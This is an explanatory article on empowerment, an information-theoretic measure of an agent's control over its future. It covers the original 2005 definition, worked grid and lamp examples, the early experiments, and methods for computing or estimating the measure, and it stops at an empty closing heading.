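# Empowerment: measuring an agent's control over its future, and using the measure to help others

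## What does empowerment measure, and how did Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv define it?

Empowerment is a quantity from information theory that measures, in bits, how much an agent could change what it later senses by choosing one course of action over another. An agent here is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot, a person or a simulated creature on a grid. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, introduced the measure in two 2005 conference papers, *Empowerment* and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They were looking for a general-purpose utility function, a rule that scores how good any situation is to be in without anyone naming a task first. Researchers have since used empowerment to score positions in mazes, to keep simulated poles upright and to have learning systems acquire skills without a reward. More recently,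 some have built assistants that try to widen a person's options instead of guessing what the person wants.

Empowerment is based on the idea that, other things being equal, an agent does well to keep its options open, because it may not yet know what it will need. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in their survey *Empowerment*, give the example that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even on a day when they have no bottle to open. They see the same preference in people's wish to be rich rather than poor, or free rather than in prison.

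Designers must specify which situations an adaptive system should prefer. Klyubin and his colleagues objected that they usually do this by writing a new utility function for each system and task, then tweaking it until the behaviour looks right. Living things appear to have something more general. Homeostasis, which keeps body temperature or blood sugar within bounds, is a partial example, but the regulated variables and the means of regulation had to evolve separately in different groups of organisms. Natural selection also gives sparse feedback, because an animal learns nothing from a fatal mistake and populations are often small. Klyubin and his colleagues therefore hypothesised that there might be a utility function that is local, meaning an agent can use it without global knowledge of the world or an endless record of the past, and universal, meaning the same function applies to every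 species.

To Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, some familiar quantities looked like special cases of empowerment, such as the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, and the money in a person's bank account. In each case, an organism with more of the quantity can do more things. Board games provided a clearer example. Othello players improved markedly once they understood the value of "mobility", the number of legal moves open to a player. A player who cannot work out the best move can at least try to keep that number high.

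Counting moves is too crude in general, because an agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has no control over anything. Counting outcomes would be better, but it requires deciding which outcomes differ. Turning a page with the left hand or the right reveals the same page, for example, but feels different in the hands. To address this, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv drew on the psychologist James J. Gibson, who argued that animals view their surroundings in terms of what they can perceive and do there, not in terms of geometry and Newtonian mechanics. They took the idea further than he would have liked by applying information theory, which he had rejected as a tool for studying perception, arguing that the world does not send messages to anyone. They answered that the mathematics works without a sender who intends to communicate.

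### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Suppose the agent is a person in a cellar who can flip a switch and see through a window whether a lamp in the yard is lit. The *state* is the full condition of this world at one moment, including the switch position, the lamp, the wiring and the weather. An *action* is something the agent can choose to do, here putting the switch up or down. A *policy* is a rule, possibly random, that gives the agent's action in each state, such as "up at dusk, down at dawn". The *sensor* delivers the part of the state that reaches the agent, here whether the lamp is lit.

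*Entropy* measures how uncertain someone is about a variable before seeing it. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die with eight faces has 3 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits, on average, that knowing one variable tells about another:

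I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Suppose the person puts the switch up and down equally often and the wiring works. An observer who knows nothing about the switch faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp, and an observer who knows its position faces none, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Cut the wire, and it falls to zero.

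If the wire is repaired but the person always leaves the switch up, the lamp is always lit. Its entropy is zero, so the mutual information is also zero, as it was with the cut wire. Yet this person could turn the lamp off at any moment. Mutual information alone cannot distinguish an agent without control from an agent that has control but never uses it.

*Channel capacity* can. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, a channel is a table of probabilities p(y | x): for each signal x that a sender might transmit, how likely each received signal y is. The mutual information between the two ends depends on this table and also on how often the sender uses each signal. Capacity is the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input,

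C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y),

and so it depends on the table alone. The working wire has a capacity of 1 bit whether or not anyone ever touches the switch.

### The definition

The 2005 papers treat the agent's body and surroundings as a channel that runs from the agent's actions back to its own sensor. Let the agent take n actions in a row from time t, and write A for the whole sequence (A_t, A_{t+1}, …, A_{t+n−1}). Write S for the sensor reading at time t+n, after the last action. The way the world works determines p(s | a), the probability of each reading after each sequence. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

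E = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

The number n is the *horizon*, the number of steps ahead at which the effect of the actions counts. Written out, the mutual information inside the maximum is

I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ],

where the sum runs over all sequences and readings, and p(s) is the overall probability of the reading s when the agent draws its sequences from p(a). The ratio is large when a reading is much likelier after one particular sequence than in general, which means that the reading gives the sequence away. If every sequence leads to the same spread of readings, the ratio is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the agent has zero bits of empowerment. The single reading at the end is a simplification that the authors chose for convenience. The same formula works with the whole series of readings, or with the contents of the agent's memory.

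Empowerment is a maximum over the ways an agent could choose its actions, so it doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves. In *Keep Your Options Open*, the journal article that followed the two conference papers, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) suggest imagining the agent's body with its controller removed, as an "empty shell". Empowerment measures what this shell could do in its surroundings.

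Using capacity also helps separate causation from correlation. Mutual information is symmetric, and it can mislead someone who only observes. People who carry umbrellas in the morning see more rain in the afternoon, so carrying an umbrella gives information about later rain without causing it. A capacity calculation assumes that the sender fully controls the input. In the terms of the 2005 papers, the agent has "free will", meaning that it chooses its actions independently of the state of the world. If people tossed a coin to decide whether to carry an umbrella, the link with rain would vanish and the capacity from umbrella to rain would be zero, as it should be. Salge and colleagues connect this with Judea Pearl's account of causation, in which one learns how X affects Y by setting X rather than observing it.

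The agent also commits to its whole sequence of actions before it starts, and reads its sensor only at the end. Engineers call such a plan open-loop, and a plan that reacts to readings along the way closed-loop. The restriction makes the problem tractable because each sequence can be treated as a single large action, so the standard theory of one-way channels applies.

Open-loop empowerment, which assumes that the agent commits to a sequence of actions in advance, can mislead when the world is unpredictable. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) show this in *Variational Intrinsic Control* with a grid they call dangerous. A narrow corridor leads into an open square whose cells alternate like a chessboard. On one colour only left and right are safe, on the other only up and down, and a wrong move sends the agent to a trap from which it rarely escapes. A correct move sometimes fails and leaves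 the agent where it was, so an agent that has committed to a sequence soon loses track of the colour it is standing on and ends up in the trap. An agent that checks its position before each move can cross safely. Gregor and colleagues computed the exact open-loop empowerment for sequences of one to six actions. It was very small inside the square, and smaller still for longer sequences, so an agent guided by it prefers to stay in the corridor. The measure underestimates the agent's control in the square and wrongly ranks the square below the corridor.

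Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios, and one grid designed to be treacherous does not refute a claim about most. Closed-loop definitions have existed since about 2010. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) restate Capdepuy's version in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. It lets each action depend on everything so far and replaces mutual information with *directed information*. At each step, this measures how much information the actions so far give about the newest reading beyond what earlier readings gave, and it adds up these amounts. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that this version can never give a lower value than the 2005 one, since fixed plans are among the policies it considers.

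Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv call the measure agent-centric because the channel ends at the agent's own sensor. In their example, a neurosurgeon notices that you can make a particular neuron in your brain fire. If you never perceive any result, directly or indirectly, that ability adds nothing to your empowerment, even though the surgeon can see it. Many later papers assume that the agent can see the whole state, and use the state in place of the sensor reading. The formula also allows the channel to end at another agent's sensor, but the 2005 papers did not pursue this.

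### Worked examples

For example, an agent might be in a large square room divided into cells, with five possible moves: stay, or go one cell north, south, east or west. Its sensor reports which cell it is in. Because nothing is random, the sequence of moves determines the final cell, so H(S | A) = 0 and the mutual information is H(S). Entropy is greatest when all possible values are equally likely, so the maximum is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach. In a deterministic world, then, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor readings the agent can reach.

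An agent in the middle of the room can end in any of 5 cells after one step, which gives log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent in place, so it can end in only 3 cells, which gives 1.58 bits. With two steps, the agent can reach 13 cells from the middle (3.70 bits) and 6 from the corner (2.58 bits). Klyubin and colleagues give the number of cells within n steps, away from any wall, as 2n² + 2n + 1, so five steps reach 61 cells and give 5.93 bits.

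In the two-step case, there are 5 × 5 = 25 action sequences but only 13 end cells. Five sequences bring the agent back to where it began, while only one leads to the cell two steps north. An agent that picks among all 25 with equal probability therefore ends on nearby cells more often, and its mutual information is 3.54 bits. If it chose sequences so that every end cell was equally likely, its mutual information would reach the maximum, 3.70 bits. An agent that always walks north has a mutual information of zero. Empowerment is the maximum, so all three agents have an empowerment of 3.70 bits when they start from the same cell.

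Noise can reduce control. If the wiring in the cellar is faulty, the lamp might do the opposite of what the switch is set to one time in ten. If the person uses both positions equally often, the lamp is lit half the time and H(S) = 1 bit. Knowing the switch position still leaves H(S | A) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty, the same as for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The difference is 0.53 bits, the most that any way of using the switch can achieve; someone who puts it up nine times in ten gets only 0.21. A 10% error rate therefore removes almost half the control. The 0.53 bits is an average rate, so over a long series of uses a person could send about 53 bits through the switch per hundred uses. Control falls to zero at an error rate of 50% but returns to the full bit at 100%, because a lamp that always does the opposite is perfectly controllable.

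These two examples lose information in different ways. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a primer on measures of this kind, distinguishes unperceivable actions, H(A | S), from unactionable sensory information, H(S | A). The agent that picks two-step walks at random has log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits of choice, but 1.10 of these are lost because different walks end in the same cell. The faulty lamp varies by 1 bit, but 0.47 of that comes from the wiring rather than the switch. Empowerment counts only information that is both actionable and perceivable. When noise makes simple counting fail, an iterative algorithm by Blahut finds the maximum for channels of modest size.

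Empowerment also depends on what the agent knows about its situation. Suppose an electrician reverses a lamp's wiring on a random half of days. For a person who cannot tell which kind of day it is, either switch position lights the lamp with probability one half, so the capacity is zero, while for a person who can tell, it is 1 bit every day. Salge and colleagues therefore distinguish general empowerment, which averages the channel over all states before taking the maximum, from state-dependent empowerment, which takes the maximum in each state. They report that general empowerment is never the larger of the two. The maps of grids and mazes in the literature show state-dependent empowerment.

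### The founding experiments

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* puts an agent with the same five moves on an endless grid and adds a box that fills one cell. The paper calculates five-step empowerment for every starting cell near the box, in four versions of the world.

| | Box that cannot move | Box the agent can push |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does not sense the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
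| Agent senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

A fixed box blocks the agent's way, so close to it the agent can reach as few as 58 cells instead of 61. Seeing the box makes no difference, because nothing the agent does can change what it would see. A box that the agent can both push and see raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 distinguishable combinations of agent and box positions. If the agent can push the box but not see it, empowerment is the same everywhere, as though the box did not exist. The two pushable versions differ only in the sensor, and the agent moves the box just as effectively in both.

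The paper's other world is a maze of ten by ten cells. Five-step empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined places, where the agent can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the most open, where it can reach 46. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv also compared each cell's ten-step empowerment with its average distance to all the other cells. The two were roughly anti-correlated, so cells with high empowerment tend to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, even though empowerment depends only on what lies within ten steps and average distance depends on the whole maze. They argued, without simulating it, that the two measures would diverge if a predator entered the maze. Once the agent is dead, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment drops to zero, while the average distance between cells stays the same.

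The maze and box experiments show that the same formula responds sensibly when the world or the sensor changes. They are weak evidence for the larger hypothesis. In these deterministic worlds the formula amounts to counting reachable outcomes, as the authors acknowledge, so a plain count would have produced the same maps. Also, no agent in either experiment acts on its empowerment or benefits from having more of it.

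The link between local empowerment and central position was still unexplained when Salge and colleagues wrote their survey eight years later. They noted that it cannot hold in general, because the world may change drastically just beyond the horizon. They also described how empowerment stops being a useful guide when the horizon is too long. With a hundred steps, an agent in the maze can reach every cell from every other, so empowerment is log₂ 100 everywhere and gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which all-knowing, all-powerful agents find no structure in the world to guide them.

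Ji, Levine and colleagues proved the link only recently, in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026). Using a closed-loop variant of the measure, they show that the states with the highest empowerment lie at the centre of the largest regions of possible futures, where a "future" is a distribution over the states an agent goes on to occupy. If the number of states is finite, they also derive a guaranteed minimum for how well an agent starting in one of these states can adapt to a reward it learns of later, assuming no kind of reward is more likely than another. The guarantee fails without that assumption, and it also fails in worlds with continuous states.

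The congress paper, *Empowerment*, examines what sort of body an agent would have if selection favoured empowerment. Its world is again an endless grid, with a source at the centre whose signal weakens with the square of the distance. The agent has the usual five moves. Its sensor has sampling points at fixed positions around the body and reports only which point currently receives the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm added and deleted points, up to a limit of 20, and kept the five best designs in each generation. Each design's score was its four-step empowerment minus a tiny penalty for each point. Klyubin and colleagues ran the algorithm at least ten times, for a thousand generations each, at six starting places.

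At the source, and ten cells east of it, the best sensors gave 4.32 bits. Twenty cells east and twenty north, they gave 2.81. The experimenters had capped the value at log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. Four steps can end in 41 different cells, so a sensor with more points might have done better. The lower value equals log₂ 7, as if the agent could distinguish seven outcomes. The sensors' shapes are more informative than these values. Near the source, the sampling points form a cluster, and the reading shows roughly where the agent is relative to the source. Far away, they spread into an arc, and the reading shows only the direction of the source. When Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv repeated the experiment for their 2008 article, moving the agent east one cell at a time, clusters scored best up to 11 cells from the source and arcs scored best from 12 onwards. Arcs also appeared in the evolving populations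 at shorter distances, where they scored worse than clusters.

The companion experiment held the sensor fixed and let the actions evolve. The sensor gave a coarse bearing to the source, with 16 possible readings, and the agent could have up to ten different jumps of at most four cells in each direction. Near the source, the best designs reached 4.00 bits, the most that 16 readings can carry, and four kinds of jump were enough. At the three starting places twenty cells to the east, they reached only 2.81 bits, with two or three kinds of jump, because the agent could not travel far enough in four steps to change the bearing much. When longer jumps were allowed, the best designs reached 4 bits at all six places. Very different sets of jumps did equally well, whereas the best sensors for distant places were almost the same in every run.

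These designs show that empowerment can serve as a selection score, and that a single score can favour different kinds of sensor in different places without anyone specifying "measure position" or "measure direction". They do not show that natural selection favours empowerment, because the experimenters put empowerment into the score and no simulated animal ate, died or reproduced. Salge and colleagues describe a test that would bear on this question, in which experimenters evolve agents for some other purpose and see whether their empowerment rises anyway.

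Klyubin and colleagues began using empowerment to choose actions in their 2008 article. They took a standard exercise in control engineering, a cart with a pole hinged on top, which a controller pushes left or right with a fixed force. They calculated the empowerment of ten pushes, with the angle of the pole as the sensor reading. Past a critical angle, empowerment drops to zero because the pole will fall whatever the cart does. They then had the controller choose, at every step, the push that led to the state with the higher expected empowerment. This kept the pole up, although the calculation included no goal of keeping it upright.

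### What an agent could do, and what it does

The formula for empowerment contains a maximum over ways of acting, and an agent may also try to maximise its empowerment, but these are separate operations. To score the cart's upright pole position, we imagine pushing the cart so as to spread the pole's final angles as widely and distinguishably as possible. An agent that seeks high empowerment instead holds the pole upright, which keeps all those possibilities open without using any of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the maximising behaviour inside the formula as a device for scoring a state, not as a model of what any agent will do.

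Ji and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with two hikers on a mountain. One stays at the summit, with every trail available, and is in control. The other exerts control by repeatedly setting off from the summit down different trails. They call the capacity, which is the quantity Klyubin and colleagues defined, *potential empowerment*. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information that an agent's actual behaviour produces, with no maximisation over behaviour. For the person who never touches the light switch, potential empowerment is 1 bit and effective empowerment is zero. Ji and colleagues note that many systems said to maximise empowerment in fact maximise the effective kind.

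Even the capacity may overstate what an agent can do. Someone who has never played the piano has an enormous open-loop capacity at the keyboard, because nearly every sequence of keys sounds different, but cannot play a tune on request. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes *objective* empowerment, which is based on how the environment actually works, from *subjective* empowerment, which is based on the agent's beliefs about how it works. It also distinguishes both from what the agent can actually do. The 2005 experiments computed objective empowerment from a complete model of a simulated world.

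Empowerment does not depend on what the agent wants, since its formula contains no goal, reward or cost. In an example from Abel and colleagues, a car with a full tank has more empowerment than the same car with an empty one, even if the driver has nowhere to go. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes empowerment as a measure of possibility and not of actual reward. Klyubin and colleagues accepted that an empowerment-seeking controller would keep the pole in the cart example upright even if someone wanted it to fall to the right. They argued that upright is still the better starting position, because one can let the pole fall to the right at any time, while a fallen pole does not come back up.

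In the congress paper, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv imagined an animal that lives in total darkness. Assume that a sensor takes resources to maintain. If the animal has eyes but nothing it does produces light, its eyes register no effect of its actions, and selection for empowerment tends to remove them. Now suppose the animal can produce a flash that its own eyes can see. It can choose whether to flash and see the result, which can add as much as one bit to its empowerment, so selection for empowerment keeps both the eyes and the flash. They say this happens whether or not a flash in the dark is "useful" in the ordinary sense.

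## How is empowerment calculated when the outcomes cannot simply be counted?

When nothing is random, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of sensor readings it can reach. This rule fails when there is noise, because two actions may then lead to the same outcome with different probabilities. The calculation must instead find the mix of actions that makes the outcome most informative about what the agent did. Continuous quantities such as angles and speeds make this harder because they have no finite list of outcomes.

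### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

For a finite set of actions and outcomes, the standard method is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It starts with a guess about how often to use each action and improves the guess in rounds.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) describes a small world with three states and two actions, A and D. From state 1, action A leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.9 and moves it to state 2 with probability 0.1. Action D moves it to state 2 with probability 0.8 and to state 3 with probability 0.2. An observer who finds the agent in state 2 therefore cannot be sure which action it took. We can calculate the one-step empowerment of state 1 as follows.

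1. Give both actions the same probability, 0.5.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is under this mix. States 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.
3. Score each action by how much its own outcomes differ from the mix, using d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ]. For A, this is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.45) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.45) = 0.683 bits. For D, it is 0.864 bits.
4. Average the scores, weighting each by its action's probability. The result, 0.7735 bits, is the mutual information under the current guess.
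5. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. A gets 0.5 × 1.605 = 0.803 and D gets 0.5 × 1.820 = 0.910, which become 0.469 and 0.531.
6. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the average no longer changes noticeably.

| | Probability of A | Probability of D | Score of A | Score of D | Average (bits) |
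|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.683 | 0.864 | 0.7735 |
| After one round | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.760 | 0.792 | 0.7769 |
| After two rounds | 0.463 | 0.537 | 0.774 | 0.779 | 0.7770 |

The capacity always lies between the average score and the highest score, so after two rounds it must be between 0.777 and 0.780 bits. Stopping early gives a value that is slightly too low. The starting guess must give every action some probability, as Salge and colleagues point out, because a probability of zero stays zero when multiplied.

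Here the equal mix was already within half a per cent of the answer, but the rounds matter more over longer horizons. In state 2 of the same world, A keeps the agent in place and D sends it to state 3, which it can never leave. Over five steps, the agent can stay in state 2 by choosing A every time, or end in state 3 by choosing D at least once. It can reliably choose between these two outcomes, so the capacity is 1 bit. But only one of the 32 possible sequences keeps the agent in state 2, so an equal mix of sequences gives just 0.20 bits. Jung and colleagues also describe an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. An equal mix gives about 0.08 bits, while the capacity is again 1 bit.

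They also computed empowerment for a standard test problem in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to collect and deliver a passenger. Each move has a 20% chance of going in a random direction. Three-step empowerment ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. It was low in the corners and higher in the centre, and it rose near a waiting passenger or, with the passenger on board, near the destination. A taxi driver would want to reach the passenger and the destination, but the calculation included no reward for collecting or delivering anyone.

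### How the number of sequences grows

An agent with k possible actions has kⁿ sequences of n steps. For the agent with five moves on an open grid, the sequences soon far outnumber the cells where they end.

| Steps | Action sequences | Cells the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 13 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion | 841 |

Listing the reachable cells is enough only when there is no noise. With noise, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs the outcome probabilities of every action sequence, which takes a lot of computation even for ten steps.

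Salge and colleagues describe a partial remedy, *impoverished empowerment*. It keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most to the capacity, extends each from its end point, and repeats the selection. Removing sequences can only reduce what an agent could do, so any error this introduces is an underestimate. A little noise helps because it makes neighbouring end points hard to tell apart, so the selection favours sequences that lead to different parts of the world.

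### Continuous states and sampling

If an agent could set a dial to any real value and read it back exactly, its empowerment would be infinite, because a real number has infinitely many digits and can store unlimited information. A computer simulation without noise has a related problem. Almost every action sequence gives a slightly different result, so every state has the same empowerment, the logarithm of the number of sequences. Researchers therefore have to assume some noise, even when the simulated world has none.

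The assumed amount of noise affects the empowerment value. *C-STEP* (2026) calculates this effect for a single continuous reading with very small Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The capacity is then the largest entropy the agent can give the reading, minus a term that depends only on the noise. Halving the width of the noise adds 1 bit to the empowerment of every state but doesn't change their ranking, so an agent that only looks for the best state would behave identically. An absolute figure such as "6 bits" is hard to interpret without knowing the noise level.

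The crudest way to handle a continuous reading is to sort it into bins and then use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Salge and colleagues show that binning can create false differences in empowerment. Suppose an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2 and its position is rounded to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 it can step to either side of a rounding boundary, but at 1.0 it cannot, so it appears to have more control at 1.5 even though the line is the same everywhere. Wide bins also hide real differences between outcomes, which makes the empowerment estimate too low. If the bins are very narrow and there are few samples, each action seems to lead to a different outcome, and the estimate is too high.

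Jung and colleagues avoid bins by sampling. For each action sequence, they draw sample outcomes from a model of the world and replace the exact score in step 3 with the average of log₂ [ p(s | a) / p(s) ] over these samples. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. This Monte Carlo method needs a formula for the probability of any outcome after any sequence, for which they assume a Gaussian distribution. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of sequences, because the method compares the samples from each sequence with every other sequence.

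Sampling error can make the estimate too high or too low, and it shrinks as the number of samples grows. Errors in the model are harder to remove. When the agent had to learn how its world worked, Jung and colleagues predicted several steps ahead by feeding each average prediction into the next. They acknowledge that this understates the uncertainty of the final outcome, which would tend to make estimated empowerment too high, but they considered the error negligible because they looked only three to five steps ahead. In a region it knows little about, an agent will instead underrate its control, because it treats its own ignorance as noise.

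Salge and colleagues report that, with this method, a simulated pendulum swung itself upright and stayed there, and that it also worked for a double pendulum and for riding a bicycle. But Jung's team had to run all of these calculations offline, and Salge and colleagues considered them too slow for robots.

### The linear-Gaussian approximation

A much faster method assumes that small changes in the actions cause proportional changes in the reading, and that the noise is Gaussian:

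S = TA + Z.

A lists the strengths of the actions, the matrix T gives the strength of each action's effect on each part of the reading, and Z is the noise. The method also needs a limit P on the actions' power, meaning their average squared strength. Without this limit, an agent could place its outcomes so far apart that the noise would no longer matter.

A standard operation on matrices, singular value decomposition, splits this system into separate channels that do not interfere with one another. Each has a gain σᵢ, the factor by which it amplifies an action. If the noise has a variance of 1 in every channel, empowerment is

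E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ² Pᵢ),

where the agent divides its total power P among the channels as Pᵢ. The best division follows a rule known as *water-filling*. Power goes to the strongest channel until another unit would do equally well in the next one, and from then on both receive some.

If two channels have squared gains of 4 and 1 and the total power is 0.75, all of it goes to the stronger channel, which gives ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. At this point, a little more power would add as many bits in the weaker channel as in the stronger one. With a total of 2.75, the stronger channel gets 1.75 and the weaker gets 1, for 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 bits.

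The power limit can also change which state scores highest. Suppose a machine has one channel with a squared gain of 4 in one position, and two channels with squared gains of 2 in another. At a power of 1, the first position scores 1.16 bits and the second scores 1.00. At a power of 4, the ranking reverses, with scores of 2.04 and 2.32. Salge and colleagues saw the same effect in their pendulum. With a weak motor, the upright position scored highest and the controller swung the pendulum up. When the motor was strong, some settings made the controller leave the pendulum hanging, since the motor could reach the other positions from there.

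Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, set out the current form of the method. They follow the path the system would take if the agent did nothing, and calculate how a small change in each action would alter the final state. This gives

E ≈ max ½ log₂ ( |CFΣFᵀCᵀ + N| / |N| ).

F describes how the actions affect the final state, C selects the parts of that state that the agent's sensor covers, Σ describes how widely the agent varies its actions, and N describes the noise. The vertical bars denote a determinant, which measures volume, so the formula compares the spread of outcomes when the agent acts with the spread that noise alone would cause. Water-filling finds the best Σ within the power limit.

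The approximation can err in either direction. It can underestimate empowerment by missing a new kind of control that appears suddenly, such as a box just within reach, or overestimate it by treating a path as open when a wall lies a short way along it. The power limit is also a compromise, because real motors have a hard maximum. Salge and colleagues knew of no direct way to calculate the capacity with such a maximum when several actions and readings are involved. Another weakness is that controllers of this type use one distribution of actions to measure empowerment and another to act. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) proposes a formulation that uses the same distribution for both.

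### A lower bound from guessing the action

Blahut–Arimoto, sampling and the linear-Gaussian method all require a model of the world. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a method that could learn from experience alone, including from camera images. They started by turning mutual information round, which its symmetry allows:

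I(A; S) = H(A) − H(A | S).

H(A) is easy to calculate, because the agent decides how it picks its actions. H(A | S), the uncertainty about the action once the outcome is known, is the hard part. It equals the average of −log₂ p(a | s), and nobody knows the true probability p(a | s) of each action given the outcome. Mohamed and Rezende replaced it with a guess q(a | s), which a neural network learns by looking at outcomes and predicting the action behind them. The average of log₂ p(a | s) − log₂ q(a | s) can never be negative, because no guess can beat the true probabilities on average. Therefore

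I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a | s),

with equality when the guess is exactly right.

For example, the faulty lamp has a 10% error rate and a capacity of 0.53 bits. Suppose the network predicts the switch position from the lamp alone. If it assigns a 90% probability to the two agreeing, the bound is 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.53 bits, which is the exact capacity. If it assigns 99%, the bound falls to 0.32 bits, because confident errors are penalized heavily. If it always assigns 50%, the bound is zero.

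A poor guesser therefore makes the estimate of empowerment too low. A poor choice of actions does the same, and the method alternates between improving the two. Mohamed and Rezende also limited H(A), because in some continuous worlds the spread of actions would otherwise grow without end. Finally, they trained another network to output a state's empowerment directly. That network only approximates the bound, so its output can exceed the true empowerment, which the bound never does. They reported that in worlds small enough for the exact calculation, agents using their method behaved like agents using the exact one.

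### Learned skills as a newer estimator

The 2015 method fixes each action sequence in advance and has proved hard to scale up. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces these sequences with *skills*, which are policies that respond to what the agent sees. Each skill has a label z. One network learns to carry out the skills, and another learns to predict the label from where the agent started and ended. If the predictions are usually correct, the skills lead to distinguishable futures, and the same argument as before gives a lower bound on closed-loop capacity. A separate policy then learns to seek out states from which the agent can carry out many distinguishable skills.

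They compared this method with the one from 2015 and with LatentGCE, a 2021 method that learns a simplified model of the world. In an arena with a simulated four-legged "ant", the new agent walked to the centre and stayed there, while agents trained with the older methods barely moved. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game like Minecraft, it unlocked 7 to 8 of 22 achievements after a billion steps of training, without any reward from the game. The best result they found for earlier methods without such rewards was about 5.5. In some runs it gathered materials, made tools and built a shelter against enemies.

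These results come from the method's developers, who did five training runs per task. The estimate is less trustworthy than the behaviour. In one version, the classifier learned to recognise skills from tiny changes in the ant's posture, which produced a high estimate but no interesting movement. For the continuous tasks, Ji, Lin and colleagues therefore used a variant that also gives credit for what the starting state reveals about the skill. This worked better, but the estimate is no longer guaranteed to lie below the true capacity. They judged success by separate measures, such as the ant's distance from the centre of the arena.

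### Choices that change the number

Even when empowerment is calculated exactly, its value depends on the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the researcher chooses to look. A longer horizon usually gives an agent more outcomes to choose from, but not always. In the three-state world of Jung and colleagues, the empowerment of state 1 rises from 0.78 bits at one step to 1.12 at two, then falls to 1.01 at five. The agent can't be sure of staying in state 1 and can't return once it has left, so its early choices have less effect on where it ends up. Ji and colleagues, in their work on the geometry of empowerment, replace the fixed horizon with a random future time, and a discount factor determines how far ahead that time tends to be.

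The choice of sensor can have an even larger effect. Ji, Lin and colleagues tested this in a version of the ant's world that contains a football. When they measured control over all 42 variables, including the angles of the ant's joints, the agent went to the middle of the arena and ignored the ball. When they counted only the ball's position, the same kind of agent went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. In the survival game, they counted only the agent's possessions. If they had also included health and hunger, the agent could have gained empowerment by learning to make itself ill in a controlled way.

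More sensing does not necessarily help. If an agent's sensor recorded every action it had ever taken, every sequence of actions would lead to a different reading, and Salge and colleagues note that all states would score the same. In the working draft *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) constructs worlds in which an agent gains any number of bits from a setting irrelevant to its task. A robot might fully control a light switch and still not know whether the door is locked. Someone therefore has to decide which variables matter, which brings back some of the hand-design that empowerment was meant to avoid.

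Another choice is whether the agent may react to what it sees. In the earlier lamp example, an electrician reverses the wiring on a random half of days, and the person at the switch cannot tell which days. If they must commit to two switch positions in advance, they have no control over whether the lamp ends up lit, so open-loop empowerment is zero. If they can look at the lamp after the first setting, they learn how it is wired and can then turn it on or off as they please.

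Directed information captures this difference. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) gives the formula, which for n steps is

I(A → S) = Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the steps t from 1 to n. The first setting of the switch contributes nothing, because the wiring is still unknown. The second contributes 1 bit, since the person now decides what the lamp will do. Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of this sum over all policies that may use earlier readings. An open-loop estimate is therefore too low for an agent that can look before it acts, on top of any error in the estimate itself.

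Finding the closed-loop value requires a harder search, because the number of possible reactions grows even faster than the number of action sequences. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) already applied directed information to policies with feedback, and learned skills are now a practical way to approximate this value in larger worlds.

### Effective empowerment

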